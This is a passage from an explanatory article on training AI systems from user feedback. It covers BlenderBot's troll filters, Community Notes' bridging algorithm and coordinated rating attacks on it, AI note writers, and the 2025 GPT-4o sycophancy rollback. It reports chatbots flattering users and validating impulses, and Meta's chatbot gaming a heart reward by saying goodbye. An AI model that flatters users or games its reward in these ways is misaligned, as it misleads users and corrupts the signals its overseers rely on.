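The researchers then used the reward model to label BlenderBot's past messages as good or bad, and trained the chatbot to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. They left out messages labelled good if the user had written something unsafe during the conversations. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new version's responses as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Visitors to the public site liked 3.5% of its messages, up from 2.1%, and disliked 1.4%, down from 1.6%.

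It is unclear how much of this improvement came from filtering out trolls, because Xu and colleagues do not report a full-size version trained without the user-level filter. BlenderBot 3x also benefited from the paid judgments, existing safety datasets and handwritten rules for spotting repetition and missing punctuation. The crowdworkers also judged responses only in conversations that the researchers considered safe.

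Training a smaller version of the model on the reward model's labels did not make it safer in hostile conversations. In the most hostile ones, the share of safe replies fell from 64% to 60%. Xu and colleagues then added examples that taught the model to change the subject when a conversation became unsafe, and others that taught it not to do so in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies rose to over 99%, with almost no loss of quality elsewhere.

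### Trolls and honest minorities

These filters treat a user's disagreement with a program as a sign of carelessness or bad faith. The program mostly learns the majority's opinion, so people who honestly hold another opinion can look just like trolls.

Suppose 100 users each label the same ten remarks, four of which are jokes about one ethnic group. Ninety users think the jokes are harmless, and ten, who belong to that group, find them offensive. A program trained on everyone's labels will probably predict that the jokes are safe, and so disagree with the ten on 40% of their labels. It would disagree just as often with a troll who reversed four labels at random. If the threshold for removal by user is 30% disagreement, all the labels from those ten users are deleted, and the next program trains only on labels that call the jokes harmless.

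The soft score can keep a user's uncontroversial labels but still remove their objections. Suppose the program gives a probability of 0.1 to the label "unsafe" for each joke and 0.9 to each of the user's other labels. With equal weights, the uncontroversial labels score 0.72 and pass a cut-off of 0.5. The objections to the jokes score 0.37, so the filter deletes only the labels that set this user apart.

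*Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites research in which African American and LGBTQ raters found online comments more toxic than other raters did. BlenderBot's data may contain similar cases. Users marked some messages as inappropriate, and crowdworkers rated 46% of these as good. Some of the users who marked that 46% were probably joking or mistaken, but others may have noticed an insult that most of the crowdworkers missed, and the clicks alone don't distinguish the two.

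In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods for finding unreliable raters. They used two datasets in which earlier checks had already identified spammers, people who answer carelessly to finish sooner. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, had answered a survey about their work. The methods often removed people who disagreed with the majority instead of spammers.

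On the safety data, two of the methods did slightly better than removing no one, as long as they removed only a few people, but none did better on the survey. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5% of raters, because removing more moved the average answer further from what the honest raters had said. For the safety data, this means removing at most six people and keeping at least 13 of the 19 spammers.

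The methods failed partly because they looked for people who disagreed with others, while most spammers gave answers that resembled everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, while honest people varied more. Trolls may be easier to find than spammers, because someone who deliberately reverses labels will disagree with others more often than someone who clicks "no" on everything. Either way, the methods would do the same harm to honest people who disagree with the majority.

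A lack of data makes the problem worse. The simulated users of SafetyMix contributed about ten labels each. In BlenderBot conversations with any thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, users gave only two or three on average, so there was little to judge them by unless they returned often. Suppose an honest user has a 20% chance of disagreeing with the program on any item, and the filter removes everyone who disagrees on at least half. The user's chance of being removed is 3% with ten items and 36% with two.

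Neither Ju and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report who the removed users were or what they disagreed about. They could have investigated this by mixing a few hundred deleted ratings with ratings the filter kept, then showing them to people from different backgrounds without saying which were which. If one group of judges consistently agreed with the deleted ratings, the filter had probably removed a faction and not just trolls.

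### Learning from chat logs since 2025

Later researchers have faced the same problem with much larger collections of conversations. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab, a tool for finding labels that are probably wrong, on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human judgments about chatbot replies. Cleanlab flagged 39% of about 322,000 judgments as possibly noisy. Plain mistakes probably don't explain so many, and trolling is even less likely to. In the collections that Zhang and colleagues examined, most disagreements between raters had other causes, such as different preferences for reply length.

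Honest people can also give misleading feedback, which no test for trolls would catch. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small language models do online tasks for simulated users by day and train each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. The users were often polite about failures. One version, which treated polite thanks as approval, collapsed in three of five runs. In another experiment, the simulated customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked, and 80% of the attempts it trained on were failures that the customers had thanked it for. Across 97 two-week runs, the models that trained on the largest share of failures generally ended up worst.

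Stricter filtering solved only part of this. When Kongsilp's system first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, four of five runs stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks. But few lessons passed the check, and by day 60 the models were no better than ones that had judged their own work.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose judging raters by how consistent their own answers are. Someone who gives very different ratings to equivalent items may have no real opinion about them, while someone who consistently disagrees with the majority probably does. In their data, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The choice of filter can therefore change the results considerably even when nobody is hostile.

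This is fairer to minorities, since the ten people who object to the jokes would pass easily, but many trolls would pass too. For example, a gaslight troll who calls everything safe is perfectly consistent. The method is better suited to removing careless raters than malicious ones, and it requires people to judge similar things more than once, which chatbot visitors rarely do.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper that shares two authors with the BlenderBot work, used WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About a quarter of the users' messages asked for a better answer and gave some indication of what was wrong with the last one. The researchers had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory reply to address the complaint, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. This raised its score on a test of how well replies suited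 particular users by only 2.5 points without filtering, but by 23.4 points when a reward model first removed the low-quality rewrites.

That is strong evidence that filtering matters, but besides harmful feedback, the paper also counts "signals misaligned with common expectations" as noise. An unusual but sincere request could fit that description. *WildReward* (2026), which trained reward models on follow-up messages from the same collection, also found the feedback valuable but sparse and noisy.

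Jin and colleagues partly avoid the problem by giving the model a short summary of each user's preferences, based on their earlier conversations. In a sample of 5,000 users, 36% preferred concise replies and 50% preferred long ones. The summaries let the model learn both preferences without treating either as an error. The model also did better when it trained on conversations from 1,268 people than on a similar amount of data from ten.

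This kind of personalisation also limits the harm a troll can do, because a troll's odd preferences mainly affect the troll's own conversations. But personalisation can't settle a dispute about something everyone sees, such as whether a site should attach a warning to a public post.

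## Community Notes and ratings that must cross political lines

X handles such disputes with Community Notes. Volunteers called contributors write short notes that correct a misleading post or add missing context, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. This approach is called bridging, and Community Notes is its best-known example.

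Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. By June 2025, about 1.15 million people had given 133 million ratings to 1.87 million notes, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Meta, TikTok and YouTube have launched similar programmes.

Community Notes collects explicit feedback, whereas Facebook's ranker had to infer what an angry comment meant. But a "not helpful" rating can still mean either that the note is bad or that the rater's side dislikes it, and the system has to distinguish the two.

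The first version of Birdwatch ignored this problem and recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were helpful. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that replaced this rule at Twitter. The paper cites warnings that coordinated groups could abuse the 84% rule, and evidence that contributors tend to rate content from their political opponents. A note's percentage therefore depended partly on which side rated it. Keith Coleman, one of the designers, says in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that on polarising topics such as COVID-19 the team wanted something that would be "found helpful, even by people who normally disagree".

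### How a note gets its score

The new method predicts every rating with a formula:

r(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here r(u,n) is contributor u's rating of note n, which is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The overall mean is μ, the contributor's leniency is i(u), and the note's quality is i(n). The contributor's viewpoint is f(u) and the note's is f(n). Their product raises the predicted rating when the viewpoints match and lowers it when they are opposed.

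The program adjusts all the numbers together until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible, without any data on who is on the left or the right. If two contributors keep giving opposite ratings to the same notes, the best fit gives their viewpoints opposite signs. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the signs are arbitrary, so a positive viewpoint doesn't stand for a particular party.

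Recommenders use the same technique, called matrix factorisation, to predict what each person will like. They need the viewpoint term because it makes the predictions personal. Community Notes estimates that term only in order to remove it. A note's score is i(n), which is roughly the average of what is left of its ratings:

i(n) ≈ average of [r(u,n) − μ − i(u) − f(u) × f(n)]

If raters approve of a note because it suits their side, the viewpoint term predicts that approval, so little of it counts as quality.

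In the June 2025 version that Truong and colleagues used, the basic rule is that X shows a note if its quality is above 0.40 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. Very poor notes get the status "not helpful", which in 2022 required a quality of −0.08 or less. Community Notes (2025) added a rule for notes that both sides reject. It applies if at least three people on each side have rated the note, neither side's average rating exceeds 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is no more than 0.3. Every other note has the status "needs more ratings", and most notes keep that status permanently.

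### Two notes and two camps

Suppose that contributors belong to two equal camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and that none is unusually lenient or strict. Let μ be 0.17, the value X's algorithm estimated from the real data. Everyone in the +1 camp rates note A helpful, and nobody in the −1 camp does. In each camp, 70% rate note B helpful.

For note A, the formula has to predict a rating of 1 in camp 1 and 0 in camp 2:

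0.17 + i + f = 1

0.17 + i − f = 0

The solution is f = 0.5 and i = 0.33. Because i is below 0.40, X doesn't show note A. For note B, the formula has to predict 0.70 in both camps, so the note's viewpoint is 0 and its quality is 0.70 − 0.17 = 0.53, which is high enough for X to show it.

A majority vote would reach the same verdict here, since note A only ties and note B wins. The two methods differ when one camp supplies more of the ratings:

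| Ratings from camps 1 and 2 | A: helpful ratings | B: helpful ratings | A: bridging score | B: bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 70% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 90 and 10 | 90% | 70% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 100 and 0 | 100% | 70% | 0.14 | 0.09 |

With 90 ratings from camp 1 and ten from camp 2, note A beats note B in a plain vote, and the old 84% rule would have recommended A and rejected B. The bridging scores stay the same because the ten ratings from camp 2 are enough to show that A's support is one-sided.

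In the last row, note A has no ratings from camp 2, so every combination of quality (i) and viewpoint (f) that adds up to 0.83 fits equally well. The program picks the combination with the smallest penalty, 0.15 × i² + 0.03 × f². Because the penalty weights quality five times as heavily as viewpoint, the program assigns five sixths of the 0.83 to viewpoint and only 0.14 to quality. In effect, it treats approval as factional until people from the other side join in. This also holds back note B, a good note that nobody in camp 2 has rated yet.

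However, a note can pass without majority approval in each camp. When both camps have rated a note, its quality score in this example is the average of their approval rates minus 0.17, so the average has to exceed 57%. A note with 100% approval in camp 1 and 20% in camp 2 would just pass, with a quality score of 0.43 and a viewpoint of 0.4.

Wojcik and colleagues compared the methods in a survey of Twitter users in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans in particular found the notes chosen by matrix factorisation more helpful, by about 10 percentage points. The team used this survey to pick the best of several algorithms, so luck may have inflated the 41%. In a new survey four months later, the chosen algorithm's notes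 reduced agreement by 26%.

### Who can write and whose ratings count

Community Notes also restricts who can take part. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors need a verified phone number, a clean record and at least six months of activity on X. Before they can write notes, they must rate other people's notes and earn a Rating Impact score of at least 5, a requirement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*. Social Media Today explains that this score falls when a contributor's rating is the opposite of the note's eventual status, and that writers whose notes do badly can lose the ability to write more.

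X also checks the reputation of raters. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives this formula:

reputation = (s − 10 × h) / t

Here t is the number of valid ratings a contributor has made, s is how many of them matched the note's final status, and h is how many times the contributor rated a note helpful that others clearly considered abusive. A rating is generally valid only if it came within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a status, so people can't build a reputation by copying known results. Someone with 15 matches in 20 valid ratings has a reputation of 0.75, which a single "helpful" rating for an abusive note would reduce to 0.25.

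The program first scores all notes, then drops every contributor with fewer than 10 ratings or a reputation below 0.66, and scores the notes again. In the 2022 data, this test and a similar one for authors removed about half of all raters and ratings.

Like the influence limiter for film sites, this gate makes an account's influence depend on its track record. The limiter measures that record by how well the account predicts one person's taste, while Community Notes measures it by agreement with the consensus. A contributor who often notices errors that both camps miss could therefore fail this gate, just as honest minorities could fail BlenderBot's filters.

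Other checks make notes less sensitive to a sudden rush of ratings. In March 2025, X began holding back every note for 30 minutes after it qualifies, while more ratings come in. If a model predicts that the note will stop qualifying, the wait can last three hours. X also raises the threshold for a note if a surprising number of people call it incorrect when they would not normally be expected to. These checks probably prevent some mistakes, but the wait also leaves misleading posts uncorrected for longer.

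### Accuracy, sharing and delay

The notes that X shows seem to be accurate, at least on the subject researchers have checked most closely. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by people who run the programme, cites a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Jay Baxter attributes this to partisanship, because someone inclined to disagree with a note will check its sources thoroughly before rating it helpful. That is plausible, though claims about vaccines are probably easier to check than many political claims.

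Notes also reduce sharing. Twitter randomly chose which users could see notes, and Wojcik and colleagues report that those who saw them were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Miller and colleagues cite two later studies with larger effects. One found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and the other that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Such studies must estimate how far the posts would have spread without a note, which is difficult. Truong and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, especially for the early stage of a post's spread.

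The benefit of a note depends heavily on when it appears. A note that cuts later reposts by 46% prevents 23% of all reposts if it appears after half of them have happened, but less than 5% if it appears after 90% have. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours for notes published between January 2021 and January 2025. ISD's *The Trust Consensus Paradox* found a median lag of more than 15 hours between a post and its note, but most views come within the first few hours.

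Most notes never appear. Only 8.3% of those submitted up to January 2025 reached "helpful" status. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* has since put the visible share at 10.9%, and Meta reports about 6% for its own programme. Some hidden notes must be wrong, redundant or attached to posts that don't need them, so a low share isn't necessarily bad. More worryingly, a study cited by Truong and colleagues found that 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them.

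Disagreement between factions can keep a note from appearing, but many notes fail because too few people rate them. In June 2026, 54% of the notes that still needed more ratings had fewer than 10, the practical minimum for a note to appear.

### Whether a faction can block a true note

Critics of Community Notes worry that a determined faction can keep true notes off its own side's posts, and the formula makes this possible. In the two-camp example, a note that everyone in camp 2 rejects can't score more than 0.33, no matter how many people in camp 1 approve of it.

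A smaller faction can also push a note below the threshold. Suppose 40% of camp 2's raters, who make up a fifth of all raters, reject note B regardless of its content. Approval in camp 2 falls from 70% to 42%, and the note's score falls from 0.53 to 0.39, just below the threshold.

Truong and colleagues found a similar tipping point when they ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Their coordinated "bad raters" rated most notes honestly but marked down good notes that leaned towards one side. When about 20% of raters did this, none of the good notes on the targeted side appeared, while notes on the other side were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to viewpoint, the attack could succeed with as few as 5% of raters.

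Bad raters who marked down good notes on both political sides had to make up only about 12% of raters to defeat X's reputation test. The test removed most of them when they were rare. Above that level, they shifted the consensus against which the test compared them, so it no longer identified them as bad. Gaslight trolls defeated the filters in the BlenderBot research in much the same way.

Even with no bad raters, the code withheld 30–40% of good notes. In a smaller simulation where every rater rated every note, it withheld only 1.3%. This suggests that many of the good notes were withheld because there were too few ratings.

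The simulated percentages are a poor guide to how many people a real attack would need. The simulation assigned raters to notes largely at random, whereas real attackers can all rate the same note, which may have only a few dozen ratings. They could therefore need far fewer than 138,000 people, which is 12 percent of X's 1.15 million raters and more than most campaigns could recruit.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes an apparent case of a rating campaign removing a note. An account called Shadow of Ezra claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A note refuting this reached "helpful" status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day it lost its status. Researchers at the Tow Center found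 at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another one. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, because notes also lose their status without any campaign, often enough that X trained a model to predict it.

In their published reasoning, the designers do not directly address organised blocking. Wojcik and colleagues wrote that they would rather miss good notes than show bad ones, because bad notes put the community and its reputation at risk. Baxter's argument about sceptical opponents supports the same choice.

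This is a good reason to set a high bar. A false note would appear to have the backing of people who normally disagree, while a missing note leaves the post as it would have been without the programme. A faction would also find it much harder to get a false note shown than to block a true one. But Baxter's argument depends on opponents who read the sources and are willing to change their minds. People who vote "not helpful" on instructions from a Telegram channel don't provide that scrutiny. Missing notes also don't harm everyone equally, because the side that posts more misleading claims gains more from blocking notes.

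Critics are right that a faction can block true notes, but nobody seems to know how often this happens. X could find out by asking a politically balanced panel to check the sources of notes that lost their "Helpful" status after a surge of negative ratings.

Goyal and colleagues propose replacing i(n) in the formula with ρ(u) × i(n), where ρ(u) measures how well a contributor's ratings track the quality of notes once the formula has accounted for viewpoint. Someone whose ratings reflect only factional loyalty gets a ρ close to 0 and has little influence on quality scores. In tests on X's data from before the 2024 US election, the method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy on widely seen notes. Simulated attacks also shifted its scores much less than the current model's. The method would probably be weaker against attackers who rate honestly until a note they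 want to block appears.

### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes. Outside developers can connect a program to a public interface, which supplies posts that users have flagged as possibly misleading. People still do all the rating, and an AI-written note has to reach the same score as any other.

AI writers have to pass their own gate first. X checks a program's 50 most recent notes for broken links, abuse and signs of opinion. After that, the number of notes it can submit per day depends on its hit rate:

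hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

An AI writer with 30 helpful notes and 10 unhelpful ones out of 100 has a hit rate of 20%, the helpful share minus the unhelpful share, and can submit up to 500 notes per day. At 10%, the limit is 50. Human writers average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, a hit rate of 1.4%, which would limit an AI writer to five notes per day.

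Of the 65 accounts that had started this process by June 2026, 32 had published a note and 19 were still active. The dominant AI writer, Community Writer, belongs to the programme's operators. It proposed 41% of all notes in June 2026 and wrote 52% of those that X showed. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X runs the six AI note writers that dominate the programme. The interface is open to everyone, but so far the operators have produced most of the AI notes submitted through it.

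The Community Writer uses contributors' ratings in several ways. One of its two writing models, CN Grok, is a version of the chatbot Grok that the operators trained on Community Notes data. This batch learning changes the model's parameters. Before the program submits a note, a filter checks the draft against the 100 most recent helpful notes and the 100 most recent failures, and rejects it if it repeats a specific mistake. These examples change as new ratings come in, so the program can adapt without retraining.

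A third component checks the ratings on submitted notes every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves contributors' time but gives the earliest raters a lot of power. A faction that responds quickly might get a note deleted before anyone else has judged it. The component considers how many ratings came from each side, so it may learn to give less weight to one-sided rejection, but Miller and colleagues don't report testing whether it does.

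Their results are otherwise good. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more notes per day, human and AI combined, than a year earlier. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. It also used only 22% of all ratings, partly because it deleted weak notes early.

The operators conclude that AI notes add to human ones. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people. They take the first figure as a sign that people found the AI note good enough. An early AI note might also discourage people from writing a better one, but the total rose so much that this effect is probably smaller than the gain.

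Miller and colleagues also cite an outside study by Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker, who built an AI note writer. It was slower than people, but its notes were rated higher after Li and Bakker adjusted for how many ratings each note received. A note can be rated highly without being accurate, and the 97% figure for vaccine notes predates AI writers. Checking the accuracy of AI notes in the same way would be more informative than comparing ratings again.

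In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes, propose training AI note writers directly on the bridging score. In their method, reinforcement learning from community feedback, an AI model drafts a note and the system simulates how different contributors would rate it. The system combines the simulated ratings into a predicted i(n) and uses it as the reward, so training makes drafts with high predicted scores more likely.

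This approach handles disagreement differently from an ordinary reward model. Suppose 90% of the training ratings come from camp 1. A reward based on average approval would favour drafts like note A, at 0.90, over drafts like note B, at 0.70. The bridging score would favour B, by 0.53 to 0.33. A model trained on the bridging score would therefore learn to write for both camps, even if one of them supplies most of the data.

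Li, De and colleagues also suggest rewarding the model for new styles and lines of research. Otherwise, it might find a single formula that wins approval and use it for every note.

The main risk is that the model learns to write notes that merely sound fair. Baxter attributes the accuracy of notes to sceptical people who check the sources. Simulated raters may predict their verdicts without checking the sources, so the model could earn a high reward for a neutral tone and a respectable-looking link. Human raters would still make the final decision, but training would have made the false notes they see more convincing.

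CN Grok is the deployed system closest to this proposal. Miller and colleagues write that its training drew on what people had previously found helpful, but they don't name the method, so it is unclear whether they used reinforcement learning from community feedback. They also don't report how its notes performed compared with those of Grok 4.20, the general model that works alongside it. They may have the data to compare them, because the Community Writer could submit a note from each model on a random 10% of posts.

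## ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal and the flattery of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because it flattered users too much. Researchers use the term sycophancy for praising or agreeing with users whether or not they deserve it. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and nothing suggests that trolls were involved.

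### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which took effect quickly because it didn't change the model's parameters. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

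As well as flattering users, the updated ChatGPT validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people in poor mental health, and that many more users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

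The restored March version was less sycophantic, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises New York Times reporting, notes that this version also had sycophancy problems.

### Several rewards in one score

OpenAI uses batch learning. Between May 2024 and April 2025 it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff train the model on examples of ideal replies and then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it.

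OpenAI does not give the formula or the weights. The simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum, like the one in Facebook's feed ranker.

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal, with a weight of 1, scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. A second signal, which predicts users' approval, scores the frank reply 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. If the second signal has a weight of 0.3, the frank reply has the higher total, 0.89 to 0.77. If its weight is 0.6, the flattering reply has the higher total, 1.04 to 0.98, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed.

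The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the changes as a whole "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", and that this primary signal had kept sycophancy in check.

The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. The business plan example shows how this could happen. With a weight of 0.3, the approval signal alone cuts the frank reply's lead from 0.30 to 0.12. A second change that favoured the flattering reply by 0.15 would, on its own, cut the lead to 0.15. Both changes together would put the flattering reply ahead by 0.03.

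OpenAI was particularly cautious about attributing the sycophancy to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from a user's earlier conversations. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The thumbs signal therefore likely contributed, but how much is unknown. Training a copy of the update without that signal would give a good estimate, but neither of OpenAI's statements reports doing this.

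### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta published a comparison of this kind for its own chatbot, Meta AI, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users can attach a heart to a reply, but only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot. The training weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety in all three, and only the weight on hearts differed. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

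| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful, bubbly tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The version that gave hearts the most weight also began saying goodbye to people who had not finished talking. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was satisfied. This habit would have scored poorly on XiaoIce's measure, the number of turns in a conversation.

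The reward model also gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely like being refused. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so Han and colleagues kept the hostile examples and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. They say in their introduction that helpfulness and safety held up alongside the 28% gain, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

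The experiment doesn't show what happened inside OpenAI, but it makes the company's explanation more believable. A fairly small weight on users' approval was enough to change a deployed chatbot's personality.

### Why the checks failed

OpenAI's offline tests, which measure a model's answers to fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test that measured signals such as thumbs-up rates, preferences between replies and how much people used ChatGPT. The small number of users in the test liked the new model. But OpenAI had just trained the model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up, so a higher thumbs-up rate would have shown that the training worked, not that its goal was a good one.

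Han and colleagues propose a similar check before release. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, their reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, so they suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less. They add that it needs to be combined with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because it mostly measures positive tone.

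OpenAI had separate checks, but none tested for flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed sycophancy for some time and were researching emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted in Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said that users preferred the version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

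OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from trial users, and later called this "the wrong call". The Decoder writes that management approved the release to prioritise engagement. Both accounts can be true, since a user who returns every day looks both satisfied and commercially valuable. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that the release was premature and broke the company's public promise of "rigorous measurement". That criticism seems fair, because the testers' unease, though vague, was the only evidence OpenAI had that did not depend on users' immediate reactions or on tests designed for other problems.

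### When sincere users mislead a system

Unlike the trolls who attacked Tay, ChatGPT's users were not trying to make it behave badly. A novelist may well click thumbs-up sincerely when the chatbot praises a chapter, but may not want it to praise every chapter, because its praise would then be worthless. Each click rates one reply, but training on millions of clicks produces a general habit that nobody has rated.

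The defences in the earlier cases would not have helped much. These users were honest and typical, so user-level filtering would have kept their feedback. Bridging would probably have failed too, because people on both sides of politics enjoy hearing that they are right, and a chatbot can tell each of them that in private.

Thumbs ratings were still useful. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback was also among the signals that alerted staff over the weekend. By then, people had used the model long enough to see that it flattered them whatever they wrote.

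Claude's users show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* examined conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy against them or by writing all their messages to a partner. Severe cases of any one kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations from users who had given feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had higher thumbs-up rates than average. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", and a rating given at the time of the conversation can't reflect that regret.

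The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that some people sincerely want to hand over decisions. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it too sometimes gave higher scores to the replies with more potential for harm. Replacing users' clicks with a more carefully trained reward model may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

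### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two statements, OpenAI made several promises:

- to train its models away from sycophancy and test for it before release;
- to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in how it uses feedback;
- to take testers' impressions more seriously, and perhaps let volunteers try some models early;
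- to offer a choice of personalities and explore "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour;
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise has the best evidence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones.

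These improvements are large, and they are relative to the latest GPT-4o, not the version that OpenAI withdrew in April. But the model had trained on a sycophancy score, and if the same grader also judged the tests, part of the gain may come from learning to produce responses that grader scores well. OpenAI doesn't specify in the system card whether the grader was the same.

OpenAI also extended its tests to related behaviour. Its October *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. The share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98% on a test of emotional reliance, and from 27% to 93% on a test involving signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model's low scores exaggerate how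 often it failed in ordinary use.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI brought back customisable personalities and a warmer tone in October 2025. Choosing a personality lets users settle some disagreements about tone for themselves, but a user who likes flattery can also choose more of it.

The promises about internal decisions are much harder for outsiders to check. The system card's section on sycophancy gives scores but no threshold that would have stopped the release. It is also unclear how much weight OpenAI now gives long-term satisfaction. The company still learns from users. When GPT-5 launched, a router chose which model would answer each message, and OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when people switched models and which responses they preferred.

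In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, though the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Other companies have the problem too. A 2026 Anthropic analysis, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

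### Manipulation aimed at a few users

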